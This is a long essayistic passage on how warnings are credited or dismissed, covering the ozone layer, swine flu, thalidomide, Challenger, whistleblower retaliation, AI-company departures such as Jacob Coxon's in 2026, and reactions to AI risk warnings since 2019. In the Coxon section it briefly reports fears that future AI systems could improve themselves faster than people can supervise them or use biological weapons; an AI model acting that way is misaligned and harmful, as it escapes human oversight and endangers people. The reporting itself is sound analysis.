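People stopped talking about the ozone hole because governments had dealt with its cause. Since the disaster never arrived, some people now doubt that it was ever coming. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the ozone hole and acid rain had never been anything to worry about, since nobody talked about them any more. The hole still opens over Antarctica every spring and, according to a United Nations assessment published in 2023, is not expected to recover fully until about 2066.

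In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere simulated a world in which everyone kept using CFCs. Their computer model included the effects of chemistry, temperature and wind on one another. These interactions matter because ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight. Destroying ozone therefore cools the stratosphere and changes the winds, and both changes affect how much more ozone is lost.

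The researchers first ran the model with actual emissions, and the results agreed well with observations. They also simulated the regulated future and a world in which chlorine stayed at its 1960 level. For the "world avoided", they assumed that nobody ever discovered the danger and that production grew by 3% a year from 1974. The 3% rate was cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17% a year before then.

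In this simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes last all year. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053 and then collapses to almost nothing within five years. The collapse begins when the air there has cooled enough to start the same reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. As these reactions destroy ozone, the air absorbs less sunlight and cools further, which speeds up the reactions.

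Without the Montreal Protocol, by 2065 a fair-skinned person in the northern mid-latitudes would burn in about five minutes on a clear summer day, compared with the 15 or so it might take now. DNA-damaging ultraviolet light would be about six and a half times as strong as in 1980. Richard Stolarski, a pioneer of ozone chemistry who worked on these projections, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did.

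The figures for 2065 assume that CFC production grows 3% a year for 91 years, to nearly fifteen times its starting level. It is hard to believe that governments would have allowed this while people sunburned faster every summer. The simulation shows the effects of unlimited CFCs, not how people would have responded to them. The figure for 2020 is a better guide to the harm prevented so far, because it assumes fewer years without a response. Even after a late response, the problem would have lasted a long time, because the main CFCs stay in the air for decades.

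Newman and colleagues acknowledge other limits, such as fixing sea temperatures in advance and leaving out chemistry in the lower atmosphere. But a separate, simpler model gave similar results, including the collapse in the tropics. The estimate is based on measured reactions and an ozone hole that anyone with the right instruments could observe, so it is far stronger evidence than Koskinen's opinion about what would have happened without the Y2K repairs.

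Molina and Rowland had already made their reputations when the simulation appeared. They had shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry fourteen years earlier, in 1995. By then the Antarctic ozone hole had opened, and everyone could see the beginning of the harm they had predicted.

### Swine flu in 1976

Critics of a warning are sometimes right that the harm won't happen. In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that about 230 men had caught it, so it could pass from person to person.

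David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the plan in March, Congress provided about $135 million, and vaccination began in October. More than 40 million people were vaccinated within ten weeks.

The pandemic never came. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among people who had recently been vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 injections, which implies more than 400 extra cases. The New York Times ran an article headlined "Swine Flu Fiasco", and Sencer lost his job a few weeks after the new administration took office.

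The preparedness paradox doesn't explain this verdict, because the quiet months came before the vaccinations. When the first civilians had their injections in October, the virus had spread no further than Fort Dix and had caused no outbreak during the southern hemisphere's winter. Unlike the water company's quiet year, those months were strong evidence that the threat was small.

The decision is harder to judge on what officials knew in March, but preparing for a pandemic was reasonable even though none came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20%. For illustration, if a pandemic killed 100,000 Americans, roughly as many as the one in 1968 did, and a vaccine prevented half of those deaths, then even at a 2% chance the programme would save 1,000 lives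 on average. About 30 people died of Guillain-Barré syndrome after being vaccinated, a risk officials did not know about in March.

But ordering a vaccine did not oblige anyone to use it. Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist who advised the CDC, had favoured making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Albert Sabin, a developer of the polio vaccine who had stood beside Ford at the announcement, came to agree during the summer. Sencer had a serious objection, because he feared that influenza would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Still, officials had treated making the vaccine and using it as a single decision, and they had not settled in advance what evidence would make them stop. Neustadt and Fineberg also thought that the specialists were too confident in theories based on little evidence. These criticisms would be just as fair if the pandemic had come.

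Sencer deserved criticism for failing to plan for a summer in which the virus did not spread. But much of the ridicule reflected outcome bias, because people mocked him for preparing for a pandemic that did not happen.

### Swine flu in 2009

Another new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and this one spread around the world. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in June, and rich countries ordered large amounts of vaccine. Most people who caught the virus recovered without treatment, and governments ended up with millions of unwanted doses.

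Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused the WHO of declaring a false pandemic under the influence of drug companies. His suspicion had some basis. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who helped write the WHO's earlier advice on stockpiling flu drugs had taken money from the makers of those drugs. The WHO's website had also described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, but the WHO removed that phrase shortly before it declared one.

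An outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had written the critical study of the 1976 programme, reported in 2011 on the WHO's handling of the outbreak. It found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the decisions. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, and for basing its alert levels on how far a virus had spread and not on how dangerous it was. The highest alert therefore sounded like a prediction of mass death, although it meant only that the virus had spread widely.

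The death toll also looked smaller at first than it was. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but many people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that about 284,000 people died worldwide in the first year (range about 152,000 to 575,000). That total is similar to estimates for an ordinary flu season. But about 80% of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza kills mostly older people, so many more years of life were lost per death in the pandemic.

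Preparation probably didn't reduce the death toll by much. In the United States, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. CDC researchers later estimated that it prevented between 200 and 500 deaths, in a pandemic that killed about 12,500 Americans. Poland bought no pandemic vaccine, and no catastrophe followed. The outbreak was milder than feared mainly because the virus was less deadly than expected and many older people already had some immunity.

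Wodarg was wrong to call the pandemic false, since a new virus did spread worldwide and kill many people. Critics were right that governments ended up with too much vaccine, but governments had to order it before they knew how severe the disease would be. The WHO made both criticisms easier by using "pandemic" to mean that a disease had spread widely, when the public took it to mean that the disease was severe.

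### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey became a national hero for preventing a disaster, though her work was about as desk-bound as a Y2K auditor's. In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe were already prescribing, including to pregnant women with morning sickness. The application went to Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

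The law at the time gave the FDA 60 days to object, after which a company could start selling a drug. Kelsey found the evidence of safety insufficient and told Merrell several times that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Early in 1961, she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling after taking the drug for months. She asked Merrell about nerve damage, and then for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. Merrell's representatives contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors that she was being unreasonable.

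In November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its manufacturer took it off the market in West Germany. Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States the following March. The drug damaged roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 known cases, in families who had taken tablets from Merrell's trials or bought the drug abroad.

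In July 1962, The Washington Post put Kelsey on its front page as the heroine who had kept a bad drug off the market. President John F. Kennedy gave her the government's highest civilian honour in August, and in October Congress passed a law that strengthened the FDA's control over new drugs.

Kelsey had insisted on evidence that the company did not have, but she had not predicted the birth defects. A reviewer who was just as strict about a harmless drug would have delayed a useful treatment and received only complaints. Outcome bias favoured Kelsey, but her decision was also sound given what she knew, because thalidomide was a sedative, there were alternatives, and waiting did patients little harm.

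The harm in Europe left little doubt that Kelsey had been right. West German women had taken the same drug for the same complaints, and newspapers printed photographs of their children. Even a rough estimate of the harm she prevented is difficult. The United States had more than four times as many births as West Germany, but if the drug had launched there in early 1961, it would have been on sale for less than a year before Lenz's warning. A reasonable guess is that thousands of children would have been harmed.

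The staff of Senator Estes Kefauver helped publicise the comparison by telling a Washington Post reporter about Kelsey. Kefauver was trying to pass a drug law, and her story could help him win support for it. The article appeared eight months after Lenz's warning.

### Credit follows a visible comparison

Kelsey got credit because people could see what happened where nobody stopped the drug. The same kind of comparison hurt the reputation of the Y2K repairs, since Italy had done little and came through well. It hurt Sencer too, because countries that vaccinated nobody in 1976 also had no pandemic. People seem to judge a warner by what happened to those who took no precautions. This is sensible, and fairer than judging only by whether the harm occurred.

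Comparison with a place that took fewer precautions can still mislead. Italy benefited from year 2000 repairs and tests that others had paid for, so it does not show what would have happened without them. Poland's decision not to buy swine flu vaccine in 2009 looked wise partly because the virus was mild, and would have looked very different if the virus had been deadlier. Ozone scientists had no unprotected planet to use as a comparison, but the hole over Antarctica showed the same chemistry at work on a smaller scale.

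Four famous cases can't show how often people get credit for preventing harm, because those who were overlooked never became famous. Cost may also affect who gets credit, since people may resent expensive precautions more. Kelsey's refusal cost taxpayers almost nothing, while the Y2K repairs cost billions.

A comparison like Kelsey's also requires some people to go without protection and suffer the harm. If a danger would reach every country at once, there may be no unprotected group to observe, and people who prevent it will have to rely on evidence from tests, near misses and models. The ozone researchers could build a convincing model because they understood the chemistry and had decades of measurements to check it against.

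## What happens to employees who warn

An employee who warns about her own company's product is asking the people who pay her to give up money. Her task is harder than that of Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the US market while working for a regulator, which had no sales to lose.

An employee might keep quiet about a danger even when a warning would prevent far more damage than it would cost her. In a hypothetical case, an engineer thinks her firm's new product has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. If she objects, there is a one in ten chance that the firm will fix the fault, so on average her objection prevents $5 million of damage. She also has a 30% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $500,000, so on average she loses $150,000. The damage she prevents is more than thirty times her loss, but she bears that loss alone and within weeks,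 while the benefit goes to strangers who will never know they were in danger. Her objection could also cost her colleagues $40,000 each, if each holds $200,000 in company shares and a delay would cut the share price by a fifth.

An employee whose fears are groundless faces the same risks, so having something to lose doesn't make her right. Colleagues who resist her may know the product better. But because speaking up is risky, silence among staff is poor evidence that a product is safe, as it was among the students in the smoke-filled room. If several engineers share a worry, each may also wait for another to take the risk of raising it.

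### Boisjoly, Rajan and the warnings nobody remembers

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned in a memo that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints could fail and kill people. On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected freezing temperatures at the site. Boisjoly and other engineers argued in a conference call with NASA that cold would stiffen the rings. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

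NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves, and one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had gone against their engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

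The engineers' case looked weaker that night than it does now. They had found damaged rings after a warm launch as well as a cold one, and they did not show NASA how often launches at each temperature had left the rings undamaged. The commission later made that comparison and found that rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

After Boisjoly testified to the commission, Thiokol excluded him from its work with NASA on the new design, and colleagues and neighbours shunned him. Thiokol was a major employer in that part of Utah, so many of them had reason to fear it would lose contracts. He went on sick leave within months and never returned. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award, and he later lectured on engineering ethics.

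Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch approval, and he testified too. Thiokol took away most of his responsibilities. The accident had proved both men right, but this didn't protect either of them inside the company. Thiokol later promoted McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint because members of Congress had threatened its contracts.

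Raghuram Rajan risked much less when he presented a paper at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005, as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. He argued that bankers and fund managers earned more by beating their rivals, so they had reason to copy one another and to take risks that paid a little in most years and, very rarely, caused enormous losses. The financial system might therefore look calm while the chance of a catastrophic collapse grew.

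That year's conference celebrated the record of Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's departing chairman, who believed that new financial products had made the system safer. According to the published proceedings, Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, defended Greenspan's view. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "largely misguided" and compared finance to transport, where people depend on complicated networks and are still far better off. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended Rajan a little against what he called an "unremitting attack".

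The financial crisis began two years later. Rajan's career did not suffer, and he ran India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. He had a professorship in Chicago to go back to, and his employer did not sell the products he criticised. We also can't tell from the proceedings why the audience resisted him. Summers gave a serious reason, but the audience may also have objected because Rajan was challenging Greenspan's main belief about finance at an event in Greenspan's honour.

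People remember Boisjoly and Rajan because the harm they warned about happened. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which had built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch tower. The ice played no part in the accident, and few people now know that anyone warned about it. In 2005, the same year as Rajan's warning, the economists Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser warned that the dollar might soon fall sharply, but it rose when the financial crisis was at its worst in 2008. Famous cases can't show how often people who warn are right, and they leave out employees who lost their jobs over a harm that never happened.

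### How often employers retaliate

Surveys of a whole workforce avoid some of this problem. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed government staff and received about 42,000 replies. About 11% said they had recently seen serious wrongdoing or waste. Of those who had reported it and been identified as the source, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or threats. The survey recorded what employees believed had happened to them, and it missed anyone who had already left the government.

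*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, reports much worse outcomes for employees. It covers 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where the researchers could name an employee who had exposed the fraud, that person claimed to have lost the job, left under pressure or lost important responsibilities. The difference between a third and 82% is probably due largely to how the researchers found their cases. They began with scandals, in which the company had most to lose and the employee's name became public, so they would have missed cases in which a manager thanked the employee and quietly fixed the accounts.

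Surveys of people who report misconduct can also give unstable results. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association of corporate ethics officers, has repeatedly asked US workers about retaliation. Among those who had reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 22% in 2011 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. The actual rate is unlikely to have more than tripled in nine years, so some of the rise probably comes from changes in how the association ran the survey or in what people count as retaliation.

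A low success rate for official retaliation complaints doesn't show that retaliation is rare. The law professor Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Government investigators ruled for the employee in only 3.6% of cases, but many employees lost because the act did not cover them or because they had complained too late.

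Retaliation is therefore common enough to worry a sensible employee, though nobody can give a reliable rate. These figures also mostly concern people who reported fraud, waste or other misconduct. Employees who warn about AI often say their company is doing something lawful but too dangerous, and there is no comparable survey of what happens to them.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from an ordinary workplace dispute. Gebru helped lead a team that studied AI ethics. In a paper written with several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, she warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the text they learn from, and write so fluently that readers imagine the models understand what they write. Managers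 told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff from it.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said Gebru had sent the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described. In his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, Google could not meet them, and it accepted her resignation. Managers also objected to an email in which she told colleagues to stop putting effort into the company's diversity programmes because they changed nothing.

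Gebru said she had not resigned. She had asked who had criticised the paper and how she could answer them, and offered to agree on a leaving date later if Google refused. Google instead ended her employment at once, while she was on holiday. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts her departure had raised but did not concede that Google had treated her wrongly.

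Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for how well they covered earlier research. If that was the usual practice, Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard, plausibly because the paper criticized a technology Google was developing. An employer may reasonably set standards for papers that carry its name, and because Gebru had also sent the email to colleagues, it is hard to say how much the paper alone contributed to her departure. In 2021, she founded an independent research institute with $3.7 million from foundations.

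### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which can become worth far more than their salaries.

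Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, though he said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the Vox report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told them it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

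Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who didn't complain were content or had promised to say nothing. Even sincere praise from a former employee became less convincing, because critics were under pressure to stay quiet.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of them, including Kokotajlo, gave their names. The six who stayed anonymous included all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies not to punish criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas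 many AI risks were not yet subject to any law.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Two years later, Jacob Coxon gave up equity that no one had threatened to take. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts on X quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

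International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes the researcher telling CNN that current models are not intelligent enough to cause human extinction. He feared future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His first shares would have vested at about the time Anthropic went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Few people would give up that much money to tell a lie, so this is good evidence that he was sincere, but it is no evidence that he was right, since people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

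Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November, a professor asked why he didn't give it up, and he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports. People ridiculed the remark online, and a few days later he promised to donate the value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Keeping the shares made him look inconsistent, but it hardly suggested that he had invented the danger for profit, because someone who owns part of OpenAI would probably lose money if governments slowed the company down as he wanted.

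Anthropic did not attack him in public. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company had always been open about the benefits and the unprecedented risks of AI. Several former colleagues and other AI employees supported him, Ghaffary reported in the Bloomberg article *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

Two of the people who agreed with Coxon were senior researchers at Anthropic, and both continued to work there. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads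 research on supervising AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

Most of the scorn for Hubinger came from outside the company. Many people treated his post as a public relations blunder or as a way to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Saying that AI is dangerous was hardly defiant at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety concerns, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Hubinger also defended the company's intentions, whereas Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's case therefore shows that an employee can state a frightening estimate and keep a senior job at a firm that already takes the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence about firms where most staff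 think the danger is imaginary.

Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose milder words for the press to sound sensible. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the fear was real, which supports part of his claim, but outsiders can't check how widely people share it in private.

Other researchers left before him or soon after. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*. Within a week of Coxon's post, two safety researchers announced they had left Google DeepMind. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, wrote that humanity might be running out of time, and said he would help more people work on preventing catastrophe, as The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports.

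The other, Josh Engels, had left three weeks before announcing it, so he was not following Coxon's example. He joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of his friends and family found the decision strange. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), which reported his move, attributed Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% to Coxon, so people may blame Coxon for it if the decade passes safely.

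If the most worried employees leave an AI company, the remaining staff will be calmer on average, even if the technology hasn't changed. The people who left will be the easiest for journalists to interview. This can distort what outsiders hear, because neither group is a fair sample of the people who know the technology.

### "Lol" and "Haaaaaa"

Some AI workers laughed at the warnings. Several people who had worked at firms such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted AI would cause mass death, and their reactions included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC report.

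Critics who gave reasons mostly objected to the evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail. Coxon had suggested that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might make and use biological weapons, but he did not explain how. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company, said that people mocked the warnings partly because the warnings were old. He said AI workers had not suddenly decided the previous week that AI would kill everyone.

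Jain's explanation counts against the idea that mockery always protects a speaker's income. He makes his living from AI safety, so he has little to gain from persuading people that the danger is trivial, and he told the BBC that several concrete risks need attention. But the BBC spoke to only a few people and reported on them because they were sceptical, so the interviews can't show how common this reaction was. They also don't show whether people who owned shares in AI companies laughed more than those who didn't.

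Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long promoted the idea of machines with general intelligence, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a doomer before he joined either company, not a programmer who became alarmed by his work. Goertzel also argues that Coxon went public with the help of an organised network. In the opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (2026), Wilcox adds that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon.

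If Goertzel is right about Coxon's earlier views, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what AI companies are like inside, because he would have raised the alarm whatever he found there. But his views can't explain why Hubinger and Marks confirmed that their colleagues were afraid. Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon seems sincere. Hiring help with interviews is ordinary for someone whom hundreds of journalists might call.

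Other mockery was unrelated to what Coxon had said. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All, Say People Trying To Sell* (2026) calls the resignation "a breakdown" and claims that Coxon thinks computers are sentient. The posts LBC quotes are about the power of AI systems and the race to build them, and a system could be dangerous in the way he described without having feelings.

The science writer Philip Ball had a better objection to the attention Coxon received. He complains in Prospect that journalists assumed the people who make a technology know best where it will lead, and so gave a junior researcher great authority while treating outside critics as mere sceptics. Working on pre-training teaches someone how fast models are improving and what colleagues fear, but it doesn't make him an expert on how governments, armies or markets would respond to a dangerous system.

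### Warners who did well

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), though its reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators who disagreed about AI to support the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that in October the speaker of New York City's council asked him to testify at a hearing. The White House, however, remained hostile to calls for restraint.

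The heads of AI companies endorsed at least part of the message. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed an open letter about the danger of losing control of rapid progress. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk supported it. An employee who asks for what the chief executive has also asked for takes less risk than Boisjoly did.

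Some employees who warned have also gained positions and money. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit the same week he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and Anthropic hired him within weeks. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, and politicians and journalists read its forecasts. The most successful are Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety and built a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

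The people best known for warning about AI have generally fared better than Boisjoly. They have rare skills, several companies compete to employ them, and donors fund research on the dangers. Rocket engineers in Utah in 1986 had fewer other places to work. But the well-known cases are also the ones most likely to have ended well. Someone with savings and a strong reputation can afford to resign publicly, while a junior employee whose visa depends on her job may say nothing. The anonymous signatures on the 2024 letter suggest that some employees were afraid, whatever later happened to those who gave their names.

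The Standard reported that Coxon still felt the strain of the attention two months after resigning, although he said he was more frightened about the world than about his own life. He told the audience at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research. He also said he might go back to an AI company.

### What the law protects

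California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, offers the most specific protection. It bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

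This partly addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter, because an employee does not have to show that the company has broken any other law. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Coxon worked on pre-training and posted his warning on X, so he probably would not have met either condition.

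A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. Like SB 53, it is meant to protect people who tell the authorities or their own managers, not people who go straight to the public.

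Congress could also weaken state protections by passing a federal AI law that overrides them. In September 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with some congressional offices, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left states free to pass whistleblower laws. The blogger thezvi quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers the draft unacceptable on other grounds.

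Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The rules also cover contractors, former employees and job applicants. Unlike the American measures, they can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach of EU law has occurred or is likely. The rules would therefore give little help to an engineer who thinks her company is obeying every rule but still building something that could kill millions of people.

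## How warnings about AI have been received since 2019

The AI warnings that critics cite as false alarms came mostly from companies and famous researchers, who usually risk less by speaking out than ordinary employees do. The best-known warnings made very different claims, some much easier to check than others, but critics often treat them as if one group had been predicting the end of the world for years.

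### GPT-2, "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fairly fluent English. It published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. The company called the limited release an experiment and promised to discuss it again after six months. News outlets left out these details in their headlines and described GPT-2 as an AI that was too dangerous to release.

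Many researchers were scornful. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that a new baby might also grow up to spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Her complaint has some merit even if the danger was real, because researchers who can't examine a model can't easily develop defences against it.

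OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning about GPT-2 was close to a false alarm for that model itself. The staged release doesn't explain much of the lack of harm, since anyone could download the copy from August onwards and little happened then either. The warning was more accurate about the technology in general, because later models made spam and fake reviews much cheaper to write. Still, critics have brought up GPT-2 ever since when a company holds back a model.

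### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter asked whether society should risk losing control to later systems that nobody could reliably understand or predict, but it didn't say that GPT-4 would cause a disaster.

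Some of the letter's strongest critics, who called it alarmist, also wanted stricter rules for AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored the workers and minorities whom AI companies were already harming. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as the start of an identity-based conflict between people most concerned about present harms and people most concerned about future ones.

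The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people who feared extinction built long chains of abstract argument, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", in remarks that the economist Tyler Cowen reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). This is a serious objection, because a conclusion can be improbable even when each step towards it is plausible. If an argument needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. But a 33% chance of extinction would still be alarming, so the objection is reassuring only if the steps are much less likely to be right than in this example.

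In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and comparing the task to dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) that the sentence left out AI's benefits and used two terrifying analogies that were sure to excite the media. The complaint about benefits is slightly unfair, because no single sentence could weigh them against the risks. But the statement also gave no reasons, so readers could only decide whether to trust its signers.

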